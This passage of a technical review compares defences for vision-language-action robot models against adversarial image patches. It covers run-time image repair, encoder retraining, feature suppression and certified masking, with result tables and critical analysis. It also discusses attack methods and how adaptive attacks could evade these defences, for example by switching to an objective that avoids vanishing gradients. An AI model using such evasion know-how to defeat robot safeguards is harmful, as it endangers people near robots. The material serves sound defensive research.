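To discount the robot, RECLAIM uses the joint angles to work out which squares the arm and gripper cover. With $Z_i$ as the steady-attention score of square $i$ and $G_i$ as the robot's coverage of it, from 0 to 1, the remaining score is

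$$E_i = \frac{Z_i\,e^{-\gamma G_i}}{\sum_j Z_j}$$

Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, so a square that the arm covers completely keeps $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of its score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a square on the arm has a $Z$ of 50 and a square on the patch has 40. After the discount, the arm square's score is about 18 and the patch square's is still 40, so the patch square ranks higher. RECLAIM joins neighbouring high-scoring squares into boxes and keeps at most five boxes.

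A mug that attracts steady attention gets no such discount. RECLAIM has to separate it from a patch in the next step.

### Scoring the edits

For each box, RECLAIM tries nine edits, including filling it with grey, blurring it and inpainting it from the surrounding pixels. It runs the policy on each edited image and measures two things. One is the box's share of the summary token's attention, which is $m_0$ before the edit and $m_c$ after edit $c$. The other is the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of uncertainty scaled to run from 0, when the model puts all its probability on one action, to 1, when it spreads it evenly. With $\Delta H_c$ as the fall in entropy, the score is

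$$J_c = \frac{m_0-m_c}{m_0} + 0.3\,\frac{\Delta H_c}{s_H+|\Delta H_c|}$$

The constant $s_H$ reflects how much entropy varies on normal images. The second term stays between −0.3 and 0.3, so the ranking usually depends mainly on attention, with uncertainty refining it. The next table shows the calculation for two edits of the same box, using invented numbers and an $s_H$ of 0.05.

| | No edit | Inpainting | Grey fill |
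|---|---|---|---|
| Box's share of attention | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Action entropy | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Attention term | – | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Entropy term | – | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| Score | – | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The grey fill removes slightly more attention, but it leaves the model less certain what to do, so inpainting wins.

RECLAIM also accepts an edit only if a different kind of edit to the same box leaves attention similarly distributed over the rest of the image. It compares the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. Suppose three objects outside the box receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the remaining attention after inpainting. If they receive 45%, 35% and 20% after the grey fill, the divergence is only about 0.002 and the edits agree. If they receive 10%, 10% and 80%, it is about 0.2, which would probably be too high. RECLAIM leaves the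 image unchanged if no edit passes this test and some further safety checks.

Neither test establishes that the box contains a patch. Covering a mug would also reduce the attention there, and two different ways of covering it might well leave attention elsewhere much the same. Lower entropy is a doubtful sign of a correct action. A patch optimised for a particular wrong action makes the model more confident in it, so removing the patch could make the model less certain.

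### Remembering edits as the scene moves

Testing dozens of edits on every frame would be very slow, so RECLAIM makes a full decision only once every 20 steps. In between, it reuses the chosen edit as long as the robot hasn't moved into the box and the model still produces a usable action. If either check fails, the robot gets the unedited image until the next full decision.

RECLAIM also keeps up to three recently edited boxes for 120 steps. At each full decision, it rescores them on the current image alongside the new candidates. This lets RECLAIM edit the right place even if the attention map misses the patch at one decision, provided the edit still scores well.

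### Results under four attacks

Zhu and colleagues tested OpenVLA on all 40 LIBERO tasks, with two starting states per task and three patch positions per state, for a total of 240 episodes per patch condition and 80 without a patch. They ran APEX on only two suites. The table shows success rates in per cent, and every row except the first uses UADA patches.

| Defence | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
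|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, no defence | 85.0 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 68.75 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAD defence | 26.7 | 61.7 | 56.7 | 18.3 | 40.83 |
| APEX | – | 41.7 | 53.3 | – | – |
| RECLAIM | 38.3 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 38.3 | 52.92 |

RECLAIM recovers about three quarters of the performance lost to the attack. Its 12-point lead over the PAD defence is about 2.7 standard errors if the episodes are independent, so it is probably real. PAD did surprisingly well for a method not designed for robots. It beat APEX on the two suites where Zhu and colleagues tested both, although APEX had usually done better on object detectors.

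RECLAIM's abstract leads with the share of tasks on which the robot succeeded at least once, which was 95%. This measure is generous because the robot had six attempts at each task. A robot with a 40% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in six attempts about 95% of the time.

With the same settings, RECLAIM also restored much of the success rate under other attacks.

| Attack | Success without defence (%) | Success with RECLAIM (%) |
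|---|---|---|
| UADA | 0 | 52.92 |
| EDPA | 3.33 | 53.75 |
| UPA-RFAS | 0 | 54.58 |
| UPA | 8.75 | 38.33 |

With RECLAIM, the success rate is nearly the same under UPA-RFAS as under UADA and EDPA, even though UPA-RFAS is the only one of these attacks with a loss that draws attention to the patch. That loss could make the patch easier to find, but it targets text-to-vision attention inside the language model, while RECLAIM searches the encoder's attention. All of these patches may attract enough encoder attention for RECLAIM to find them.

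The tests favoured RECLAIM because the patches stayed at fixed positions in the image for the whole episode, which suits a defence that looks for steady attention and reuses its boxes. RECLAIM wouldn't have that advantage with a wrist camera, whose view moves. Zhu and colleagues also made all the patches in advance and didn't optimise any of them to evade RECLAIM.

The defence barely worked on NORA, a smaller VLA model. NORA completed 61.25% of tasks without a patch, 37.08% with a UADA patch, and 40.12% with both the patch and RECLAIM. The 3-point gain could easily be due to chance. Some runs may also be missing, because 40.12% doesn't correspond to a whole number of episodes out of 240. So far, only the OpenVLA results show a large recovery.

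### Which parts of RECLAIM matter

Zhu and colleagues also ran versions of RECLAIM with a component removed or restricted. The overlap column gives the area shared by the edited region and the patch, divided by the total area they cover together, averaged over the steps.

| Version | Success under UADA (%) | Overlap with the patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full RECLAIM | 52.92 | 50.83 |
| Without the discount for the arm | 50.42 | 46.27 |
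| Inpainting only | 47.92 | 49.36 |
| Grey fill only | 37.50 | 32.04 |
| Without joint scoring | 7.08 | 14.94 |
| Without memory | 4.17 | 16.90 |

The version without joint scoring replaces every candidate box from the attention map with grey. Its 7% success rate is strong evidence that encoder attention alone locates patches poorly, even after the discount for the arm. The attention map gives RECLAIM a short list that includes the patch often enough to be useful, and RECLAIM then picks out the patch mainly through trial edits. Zhu and colleagues didn't remove the agreement test by itself, so its contribution is unknown.

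Removing the discount for the arm, the most robot-specific part of the method, lowered success by only 2.5 points. That is six episodes out of 240 and could easily be chance. The whole drop came from the Goal suite, where success fell from 65.0% to 53.3%.

Removing the memory does a surprising amount of damage, since RECLAIM then makes a fresh decision on every frame and should be more up to date. But this version also stops holding each edit for 20 steps, so the patch may keep reappearing whenever a single decision goes wrong. The running attention average is probably worse too, because it mostly reflects the last five or so decisions, which normally span about 100 steps but only five when RECLAIM decides at every step. The experiment changes all of this at once, so it doesn't show how much the remembered edits themselves contribute.

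### The cost when nothing is wrong

A defence runs all the time, usually when there is no attack. The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in per cent without and with RECLAIM. The harmless patches are the shuffled UADA patch and the plain grey square, which barely affected the undefended robot.

| Suite | No patch | Shuffled patch | Grey patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.0 → 85.0 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 58.3 |
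| Object | 80.0 → 85.0 | 83.3 → 86.7 | 76.7 → 73.3 |
| Goal | 60.0 → 70.0 | 81.7 → 76.7 | 61.7 → 76.7 |
| Long | 50.0 → 30.0 | 43.3 → 18.3 | 53.3 → 28.3 |
| Average | 68.75 → 67.5 | 69.6 → 61.25 | 67.9 → 59.2 |

Without a patch, success on Long fell from 50% to 30% (ten successes to six in 20 episodes), which is too small a sample to mean much by itself. But success also fell by 25 points with each harmless patch, tested over 60 episodes, so the loss on long tasks is almost certainly real. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small errors from editing build up over a long task. Success on Spatial also fell by almost 22 points with a grey patch, although they describe the loss as concentrated in Long.

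RECLAIM more likely loses these episodes by editing areas outside the patch, including some that the robot needs, than by mistaking the harmless patch for an attack. The overlap between its edits and the patch was only 1.5% for the shuffled version and 0.8% for the grey one.

### Six seconds of thinking

Zhu and colleagues measured how long each defence takes to produce an action on RTX 4090 GPUs. They first made the PAD defence's mutual-information calculation about a hundred times faster without changing its output. They estimate that the original code would have taken 10.6 seconds per step.

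| Defence | Mean time per step (seconds) | Extra GPU memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0 |
| RECLAIM | 0.55 | 0 |
| PAD defence | 2.42 | 4.3 |
| APEX (Object and Goal only) | 6.26 | 4.5 |

RECLAIM's mean time doesn't show how unevenly it runs. An ordinary step takes 0.26 seconds, but a full decision takes 5.85 seconds. On a physical robot with the same hardware, the arm would move for about five seconds, stop for nearly six, and then move again. These pauses might be tolerable for stacking bowls, which stay where they are, but they would be much worse for pouring, catching or working near people. The simulator pauses during each decision, so the success rates don't account for any effect of the delay.

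Delay matters because removing a patch doesn't undo the movements it has already caused. *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay by attacking OpenVLA-OFT with EDPA, removing the patch completely after a set time and letting the robot continue. The delay was timed from when the patch first changed the actions more than a random patch usually does. OpenVLA-OFT predicts eight steps at a time, which together last 0.4 seconds. The table gives the percentage of episodes on Long that the robot could still complete.

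| Removed after | EDPA patch | Random patch | Equal-sized errors in one random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 77.9 | 94.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.4 seconds | 70.7 | 93.3 | 96.0 |
| 0.8 seconds | 64.9 | 94.6 | 94.6 |
| 2 seconds | 36.2 | 95.7 | 87.0 |

Without any perturbation, the robot completed all the episodes compared. The last column shows the most informative control, in which Wu and colleagues pushed the robot's actions off course by as much as the patch did, always in the same randomly chosen direction. The robot usually recovered, so the size of the errors can't explain the patch's effect. The optimised patch evidently leads the robot into situations that are unusually hard to get out of.

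The experiment on OpenVLA-OFT used a different model and removed the patch perfectly, so its results apply only roughly to RECLAIM. Still, if someone placed a patch just after a full decision, RECLAIM might not search for it for up to 20 steps, and in that experiment a delay of only 16 steps left about a third of the episodes beyond recovery. Making full decisions more often would shorten the delay, but each extra decision would stop the robot for several seconds.

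### Suppressing the patch inside the model

Editing the model's internal state could be much faster than editing the image. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Detect and Suppress* on π0.5 and on SmolVLA, a smaller VLA model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. One feature became active when a UADA patch was in view. A linear detector checks the internal state at each step, and when it finds a patch, the defence subtracts some of that feature from every token.

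On π0.5, the detector caught 82% to 85% of the attacked steps and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of unattacked steps. The repair was much less effective. The table shows success rates in per cent on the Long suite, with the patch appearing briefly three or ten times per episode. Each cell covers 500 episodes.

| Version | π0.5, no patch | π0.5, 3 times | π0.5, 10 times | SmolVLA, no patch | SmolVLA, 3 times | SmolVLA, 10 times |
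|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.4 | 46.8 | 26.0 | 41.4 | 18.6 | 6.2 |
| Suppression when detected | 54.6 | 49.2 | 32.4 | 36.6 | 19.6 | 7.6 |
| Suppression always on | 35.2 | 9.4 | 16.2 | 19.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 |

Only the 6.4-point gain on π0.5 is too large to be easily explained by chance. Constant suppression severely reduced performance, so the feature must also carry information that the robot uses in normal work. On SmolVLA, even suppressing the feature only when an attack was detected seems to have lowered performance by almost five points when there was no patch.

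Horiba and colleagues also triggered the suppression with perfect knowledge of when the patch was present. When the patch appeared ten times, π0.5 succeeded in 29.2% of episodes, barely more than with no defence and far below its 54.4% without a patch. A better detector would therefore not have helped much, because subtracting one feature doesn't restore what the patch corrupted.

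## Can training make the model resistant?

A developer can retrain the vision encoder so that a patch changes its output less. This requires extra computation before deployment but, unlike repairing images while the robot runs, does not slow the robot.

### Matching the clean features

Xu and colleagues retrained OpenVLA's encoder against EDPA, their own patch attack. They keep a frozen copy of the original encoder, $E_0$, and train a second copy, $E$, to minimise

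$$\alpha\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2 + (1-\alpha)\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2$$

Here $v$ is a clean frame, $v\oplus\delta$ is the same frame with a patch on it, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The first term keeps the features of clean frames close to the original encoder's, so the developer can put the new encoder into OpenVLA without retraining the language model. The second term pulls the features of a patched frame towards the original encoder's features for the clean frame.

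Suppose a visual token had only two features, and the original encoder gave (1, 0) on the clean frame. If the new encoder gives (0.9, 0.1) on the clean frame and (0.4, 0.6) on the patched one, the squared distances from the original output are 0.02 and 0.72. The loss is their average, 0.37, and nearly all of it comes from the patched frame.

The second term also applies to the squares under the patch, so it trains the encoder to infer the hidden part of the scene from the rest of the image. The encoder can't do this if the patch hides an object that could be anywhere. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that training on patches that cover important objects could harm the encoder.

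An encoder trained on one fixed patch might learn to ignore only that pattern. Xu and colleagues therefore keep optimising the patch with EDPA during training, use every intermediate version, and restart from random noise every 1,000 training steps. They take one attack step per training step, so each training patch is optimised for at most 1,000 steps, compared with up to 50,000 in their attack experiments. As a result, the encoder is trained on varied patches, but probably few that are fully optimised.

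### What "mitigates" means here

Xu and colleagues write that their defence "effectively mitigates" the damage. The table shows OpenVLA's failure rates in per cent before and after retraining the encoder.

| Suite | No patch | Noise patch | UPA | EDPA | UADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1 → 17.9 | 34.8 → 19.4 | 99.1 → 46.6 | 100 → 39.4 | 98.9 → 65.4 |
| Object | 12.0 → 17.3 | 39.2 → 16.0 | 92.1 → 43.9 | 100 → 58.6 | 92.5 → 58.8 |
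| Goal | 26.9 → 22.8 | 37.9 → 23.0 | 98.9 → 68.3 | 100 → 73.9 | 98.6 → 91.6 |
| Long | 48.1 → 49.0 | 74.9 → 50.2 | 99.6 → 86.7 | 100 → 91.2 | 99.6 → 97.4 |
| Average | 25.3 → 26.8 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 97.4 → 61.4 | 100 → 65.8 | 97.4 → 78.3 |

The retrained robot completes almost three quarters of its tasks without a patch and about a third with an EDPA patch in view. Retraining therefore removes about half of the damage from EDPA, and just over a quarter of the damage from UADA. On Long it achieves very little, since the robot still fails at least 86% of episodes under each of the three optimised attacks. Overall, retraining is a real improvement over certain failure, but nobody could rely on the robot when an attacker can still stop it two times out of three. RECLAIM, the run-time defence by Zhu and colleagues, did better under EDPA, with 54% success compared with 34% for retraining, although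 in a smaller test with different patch positions.

Training raised the failure rate on clean frames by an average of 1.5 points, but some suites changed more. The rate rose by 5.3 points on Object and 3.8 on Spatial, and fell by 4.1 on Goal. The failure rate on Goal before training was six points above the one OpenVLA's developers published, so the apparent improvement may be partly chance.

Random noise patches hardly affect the retrained robot, but EDPA's optimised patches still make it fail two thirds of the time. Testing a defence with random patches therefore can't show that it resists optimised ones.

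The encoder was not trained on UADA or UPA patches. It resists UPA slightly better than it resists EDPA, but it resists UADA considerably worse. A plausible reason is that UADA's gradient runs through the language model to the action, so UADA can exploit feature errors that are small by the squared distance used in training but move the arm a long way.

Xu and colleagues don't say whether they optimised new patches against the retrained encoder or reused the old ones. If they reused the old patches, an attacker with access to the new encoder would probably do more damage than the table shows.

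### Training the model to keep its attention in place

Zhang, Yin and colleagues, who developed the AGSD attack, argue that a defence should preserve where the model attends when it produces an action, as well as matching features. Their defence is Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning (SARF). In *VLAGuard*, two of the same researchers (Yin and Zhang, 2026) extend SARF to sequences of frames and call the extended version Attention-Protective Fine-Tuning (APFT).

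APFT uses two copies of OpenVLA. The teacher is the original model, which stays frozen and processes four consecutive clean frames. The student processes the same frames with a patch added, and only its vision encoder changes. The training loss is

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{feat}} + L_{\text{att}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{geo}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{time}}$$

The term $L_{\text{feat}}$ is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the student's visual tokens and the teacher's. It has much the same purpose as the second term in the loss that Xu and colleagues used.

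The largest weight belongs to the attention term,

$$L_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{KHQ}\sum_{t,h,q} D_{\text{JS}}\big(P^{T}_{t,h,q}\,\|\,P^{S}_{t,h,q}\big)$$

where $P^{T}_{t,h,q}$ is the teacher's attention from action token $q$ to the visual tokens, in head $h$ on frame $t$, and $P^{S}_{t,h,q}$ is the student's. $K$, $H$ and $Q$ are the numbers of frames, heads and action tokens. $D_{\text{JS}}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which RECLAIM also uses to compare distributions of attention. Minimising the loss moves the student's attention off the patch and back to where the teacher's was.

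For $L_{\text{geo}}$, the developer computes the similarity between every pair of visual tokens in each model and penalises differences between the two models. A pair gets more weight if the teacher's text-to-vision attention marks both tokens as relevant. This is meant to preserve the shape of the bowl, for example, rather than the background.

The last term, $L_{\text{time}}$, compares how the teacher's and student's attention changes from one frame to the next. Suppose the teacher's attention to the bowl rises from 0.2 to 0.5 as the hand approaches, while the student's stays at 0.2 because the rest remains on a patch. The changes are 0.3 and 0, so the squared difference is 0.09 before weighting. SARF omits this term.

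Protecting features and protecting attention are less different than they sound, because both defences change only the encoder and so can restore attention only by restoring features. The attention term adds information from the language model about which feature errors matter. Even a small error can matter a great deal if it points towards the action tokens' queries.

### Near-complete recovery in simulation

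The next table compares average failure rates, in per cent, for OpenVLA on LIBERO. The results for the encoder trained by Xu and colleagues come from their paper, except the AGSD result, which comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues. VLAGuard's attack, VASA, is AGSD with an extra term that smooths the patch for printing. The two papers report identical failure rates for VASA and AGSD on all three undefended models, so the table lists them as one attack.

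| Attack | Encoder trained by Xu and colleagues | SARF | APFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 26.8 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| Random patch | 27.2 | 24.6 | 24.1 |
| UPA | 61.4 | 26.0 | 24.7 |
| UADA | 78.3 | 26.8 | 25.0 |
| EDPA | 65.8 | 27.4 | 25.7 |
| AGSD or VASA | 96.6 | 28.6 | 25.9 |

With APFT, the failure rate under attack falls from 100% to 25.9%, which matches the average of the four suites (15.6%, 12.8%, 23.6% and 51.4%). Without a patch, APFT's failure rate is 23.3%, almost the same as the original model's 23.2%. If these results hold up, a patch covering 5% of the image can cause only about one extra failure in forty episodes.

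The earlier defence, training on EDPA patches, gives OpenVLA almost no protection against a patch that targets attention (96.6% in the last row), although this result comes from the developers of a rival method.

### How far can these results be trusted?

For the last row of the table, Yin and Zhang used an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. They optimised new VASA patches against the retrained model, with access to its gradients. Zhang, Yin and colleagues did the same with AGSD for SARF. This is a better test than reusing old patches, but in both cases the attacker kept the same objective, which gives most weight to capturing attention, the effect the defence trains the model to prevent.

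The attacker may also have had too little gradient to start from. VASA's attention loss, like AGSD's, uses weights after the softmax, so its gradient nearly vanishes if APFT leaves the patch with little attention. The attack could then fail even if a damaging patch exists. UADA doesn't depend on that loss, so an attacker could use it to optimise a new patch against the retrained model. Neither paper describes doing this or reports how many steps the adaptive attack ran.

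VLAGuard's tables list several results for the encoder trained by Xu and colleagues in the wrong rows. On Object, for instance, the 43.9% they measured under UPA appears under UADA, and the 58.6% they measured under EDPA appears under UPA. On Long, two entries match SARF's results instead of theirs. The SARF paper gives all these rates exactly as Xu and colleagues published them, so it probably copied them rather than running that defence again on the same patches.

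The experiments with parts of the defence removed have a more serious problem. The SARF paper describes them as tests on the Spatial suite, while VLAGuard describes them as tests on LIBERO, and its results for full APFT match the average over all four suites. The two papers test different defences, apparently on different tasks, yet eight of the fifteen comparable results are identical, including their error margins, so at least one of the descriptions must be wrong.

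One of the duplicated results is the main evidence for protecting attention. Without $L_{\text{att}}$, the failure rate under attack is 87.5%, compared with 17.0% for full SARF on Spatial and 25.9% for full APFT. An effect that large would probably remain after corrections to the tables. But the attack in this test targets attention, and neither paper repeats the test with EDPA or UADA. The attention term therefore helps against attention-capturing patches, but it may not be needed against patches in general. Removing $L_{\text{time}}$, the addition that distinguishes APFT from SARF, raises the failure rate only from 25.9% to 28.6%.

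### The physical trials

Yin and Zhang ran 2,000 trials on a PiPER arm, with 100 for each combination of task and condition. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Task | Original, no patch | Original, patch | Encoder trained on EDPA, patch | APFT, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 79 | 28 | 50 | 76 |
| Open a drawer | 75 | 25 | 45 | 70 |
| Sort a cube | 70 | 24 | 43 | 66 |
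| Pour liquid | 68 | 24 | 36 | 64 |
| Stack cubes | 66 | 14 | 29 | 61 |
| Average | 71.6 | 23.0 | 40.6 | 67.4 |

The averages are correct, and the rise from 23.0% to 67.4% is too large to be chance with 500 trials per condition. The remaining gap from the unattacked robot's result is about 1.5 standard errors. SARF gave a similar recovery on three tasks, from 23.0% to 65.0%. The two experiments may share some trials, since their first three results for stacking are the same (66%, 14% and 29%).

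Zhang, Yin and colleagues say that every version of the robot in the SARF trials faced the same printed patch, so those trials tested an attacker who didn't know about the defence. Yin and Zhang also say the attack was the same in their example runs. They report no trials of the APFT robot without a patch, so it is unknown how much the defence worsens a physical robot's performance when no patch is present.

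### Training on ordinary damage

Some developers train on a broad mixture of image problems instead of optimised patches. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) use 28 kinds of disturbance, 16 to the image and 12 to the instruction, and hold some back for testing. In the first stage, they train OpenVLA for 50,000 steps to produce the correct actions from corrupted instructions and then corrupted images, with the corruption becoming more severe. In the second, they train it for 8,000 steps on clean data at a tenth of the learning rate to recover precision.

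Four of the disturbances are localised, and training included this type of damage. The success rates before and after training are given as percentages.

| Change to the image | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.25 → 69.25 | 96.5 → 95.75 | 89.75 → 92.5 |
| One masked square | 35.75 → 39.75 | 94.5 → 95.25 | 87.25 → 92.25 |
| Several masked blocks | 55.5 → 60.75 | 93.5 → 95.75 | 91.0 → 92.5 |
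| One square erased to a constant | 37.5 → 41.75 | 94.5 → 96.75 | 86.75 → 93.0 |
| One square of random noise | 50.25 → 57.75 | 92.5 → 95.25 | 90.0 → 91.75 |

OpenVLA gains 4 to 7.5 points, which leaves it far below its clean success rate. The other two models had little to gain because these patches barely affected them. π0's clean success rate also rose by almost three points, so part of its improvement may come from more training.

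None of these patches is optimised, and results from the encoder trained by Xu and colleagues show that resistance to noise patches is weak evidence of resistance to optimised ones. STRONG-VLA may help against UADA or EDPA, but Xie and colleagues didn't test it against either attack.

They also report that the benefit barely extends to image disturbances left out of training. On those, OpenVLA's average success rose from 68.56% to 68.63%. The two-stage schedule seems to matter mainly for text. For image disturbances seen in training, mixing clean and corrupted data in a single stage gave 51.13%, compared with 51.25% for the full method.

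*RobustVLA* (2025) automates the choice of disturbances by treating it as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm tries each kind of noise and increasingly picks those that harm the policy most. When Xie and colleagues compared the methods under strong random noise over the whole image, OpenVLA completed 60.9% of tasks with RobustVLA and 1.0% with STRONG-VLA. They attribute the difference to the stronger noise in RobustVLA's training. The comparison shows that resistance can depend closely on the training examples, though it did not test localised patches.

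### What each defence costs

| | Encoder training by Xu and colleagues | SARF and APFT | STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that change | vision encoder | vision encoder | small added matrices throughout OpenVLA |
| Access during training | encoders for image and text | whole model, including its attention | whole model |
| Training data | images and instructions, with EDPA patches | clean frames and instructions, with AGSD or VASA patches | demonstrations with recorded actions, corrupted and clean |
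| Change in OpenVLA's clean failure rate | +1.5 points | +0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.0 point |
| Optimised attacks not used in training | partial resistance to UADA and UPA, almost none to AGSD | strong resistance reported to UADA, UPA and EDPA | not tested |

A company that releases its model openly can do any of this training, but the new weights would be open too, so an attacker could study them. A company that only rents access to someone else's model cannot do this training.

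All the evidence of resistance to optimised patches comes from OpenVLA. Xu and colleagues attacked OpenVLA-OFT and π0 but did not defend either model. Zhang, Yin and colleagues chose OpenVLA because its attention from action tokens to the image is easy to read, and they note that working with a model such as π0 would first require finding the equivalent pathway.

Both groups ran their defence experiments in simulation with patches covering about 5% of the image, and neither reports results for a larger patch or for several at once. They also did not test faint perturbations like ADVLA's, for which encoders trained against low-amplitude noise are the more natural defence.

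## Can a defence be guaranteed, and would it cover scattered perturbations?

Many defence results so far come from tests on patches the attacker finished before the defence was in place, and an adaptive attack might do much more damage.

Research on image classifiers gives good reason to doubt defences that have been tested but not proven. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defences and found that seven relied on making the attacker's gradients useless. They worked around this and broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defences, although the developers had generally tried adaptive attacks.

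### New patches against a retrained encoder

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, retrained OpenVLA-OFT's encoder on EDPA patches, then made new patches against the retrained encoder, using 50,000 optimisation steps against each version of the model. The table gives success rates (%) with a patch in both camera views.

| Vision encoder | Goal, old patches | Goal, new patches | Long, old patches | Long, new patches |
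|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.2 | 22.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Retrained on EDPA patches | 96.2 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 43.8 |
| Update transferred from other tasks | 95.4 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 46.6 |

On Long, retraining the encoder protects almost completely against the old patches, but with new patches the robot fails more than half of its tasks. This is still much better than with the original encoder. The attacker optimised the patches for the two cameras separately, so optimising them jointly might do more damage.

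The last row shows the team's own defence. They retrain the encoder on the Spatial and Object suites, average the two resulting weight changes, rescale the average to the typical size of a single change, and add it to the Goal or Long model. This works about as well as retraining on the target tasks, and it weakens by a similar amount when the attacker makes new patches.

Changing the attack's objective can weaken a defence even more than making new patches. With its encoder retrained on EDPA patches, the original OpenVLA completed 60.4% of Goal tasks under EDPA but only 2.8% under AGSD. With SARF, it completed 74.6% under EDPA and 73.0% under AGSD.

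### Which other defences have faced an adaptive attack?

SARF and APFT have been tested against adaptive attacks, but only with the objective they were trained to resist. The tests of RECLAIM, the PAD defence and APEX by Zhu and colleagues included no adaptive attacks, and the tests of STRONG-VLA and BYOVLA included no optimised patches at all.

Wang, Xu and Li tested two adaptive attacks on their own defence, Visual-Proprio Consistency (VPC). Like RECLAIM, VPC uses the joint angles to work out where the arm should appear in the image. It compares this position with the places where the encoder's features look like a robot, and a "phantom robot" makes the two disagree. For example, if 80% of the robot-likeness lies on the arm and 20% lies on a patch 100 pixels away, the disagreement score is $\sqrt{0.2\times100^2}$, or about 45 pixels. When the score is too high, VPC stops the encoder from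 attending to the visual tokens that contribute most to the score.

One adaptive attack was designed to leave the robot's features unchanged, and the other to keep the disagreement score low. Both did less damage than the ordinary attacks. This suggests that an attacker has to give up some damage to avoid detection, but other attacks could still avoid it while giving up less. VPC also never hides the squares where the arm should be, so it might detect a perturbation on the arm, where ADVLA's attention maps mostly point, without being able to remove it.

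### What a certificate is

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated set can change the result in a stated way. Within that set, defenders don't need to guess what an attacker will try. Certificates against patches usually cover any pixel values inside a patch of limited size.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) introduced double masking for image classifiers. Suppose an image of a mug is divided into four squares in a row, and an attacker has put a patch on square 3. The classifier outputs "toaster" whenever the patch is visible. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they mask each square in turn, first alone and then with a second mask added.

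| First mask | Alone | Plus mask 1 | Plus mask 2 | Plus mask 3 | Plus mask 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1 | toaster | toaster | toaster | mug | toaster |
| Square 2 | toaster | toaster | toaster | mug | toaster |
| Square 3 | mug | mug | mug | mug | mug |
| Square 4 | toaster | toaster | toaster | mug | toaster |

A majority vote over the single-mask predictions would give "toaster". PatchCleanser instead checks the prediction that disagrees with the majority and accepts it if it stays the same whichever second mask is added, so here it accepts "mug".

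Every row includes a case where mask 3 hides the patch. If the classifier recognises the clean mug under every pair of masks, that case always gives "mug", so the attacker can't make a whole row give the same wrong answer. The defender can test every pair on the clean image, and if the classifier recognises the mug each time, no patch that fits under one of the masks can change the answer.

### How CertVLA applies masking to a robot

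A robot's predicted movements are continuous numbers that change slightly whenever a mask hides part of the scene, so requiring predictions to match exactly would reject almost everything. In *CertVLA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead require them to match within a tolerance. Several of them had also developed UPA-RFAS.

Let $A_i$ be the action that the model predicts with mask $i$ on the image, and $A_{ij}$ the action with masks $i$ and $j$. CertVLA measures the average difference $d$ between them, relative to the range of possible movements, and divides it by the amount of difference that is normal for that pair:

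$$z_{ij} = \frac{d(A_{ij},A_i)}{Q_{ij}+\epsilon}$$

$Q_{ij}$ is the 95th percentile of the difference on clean episodes, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A difference of 0.06 gives a score of 1.2 if $Q_{ij}$ is 0.05, and a score of 3 if it is 0.02. Dividing by $Q_{ij}$ accounts for masks that often hide something important, such as the gripper.

CertVLA accepts action $A_i$ if its score is at most a threshold $\tau$ for every choice of second mask. The following example uses three masks, invented scores and $\tau = 1.5$.

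| First mask | Second mask 1 | Second mask 2 | Second mask 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Mask 1 fails its third check. Mask 2 passes all its checks, so the robot carries out $A_2$ and CertVLA doesn't need to try mask 3. Suppose the patch lies under mask 3. The score of 1.2 then compares $A_2$ with a prediction from an image without any of the patch's pixels. CertVLA requires every comparison to pass because it can't identify which one uses the patch-free image. The patch may still be visible in the image that produced $A_2$, but it can't have moved the action beyond the tolerance.

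If no mask passes, the robot carries out the action with the lowest score found so far, and CertVLA marks it as uncertified.

### One action, an episode or a completed task?

A certificate for one action doesn't protect the rest of the episode. Wu and colleagues found that two seconds under a patch left most Long episodes beyond recovery, even after the patch was removed. CertVLA therefore certifies an episode only if every prediction in it passes, and it allows the patch to move between predictions.

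Even this doesn't prove that the robot completes its task. The episode certificate guarantees that each action is close to one the model would have predicted from the same position with the patch and part of the scene hidden. This guarantees success only if every sequence of actions within the tolerance reaches the goal. Lu, Peng and colleagues state that they assume this, but it would be very hard to verify for a real task.

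CertVLA also certifies an episode after it has happened, whereas PatchCleanser can certify a clean image in advance against every allowed patch. A different patch might therefore lead to an episode that CertVLA cannot certify. If the mask that hides the patch passes all its checks on the clean scene, the patch can't prevent certification, because none of its pixels appears in those checks. But the threshold is chosen to ensure only that at least one mask passes on clean scenes, so the mask that hides the patch may fail. The certified success rates below are measurements for the patches tested, not lower bounds for all patches.

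### The size limit and the threshold

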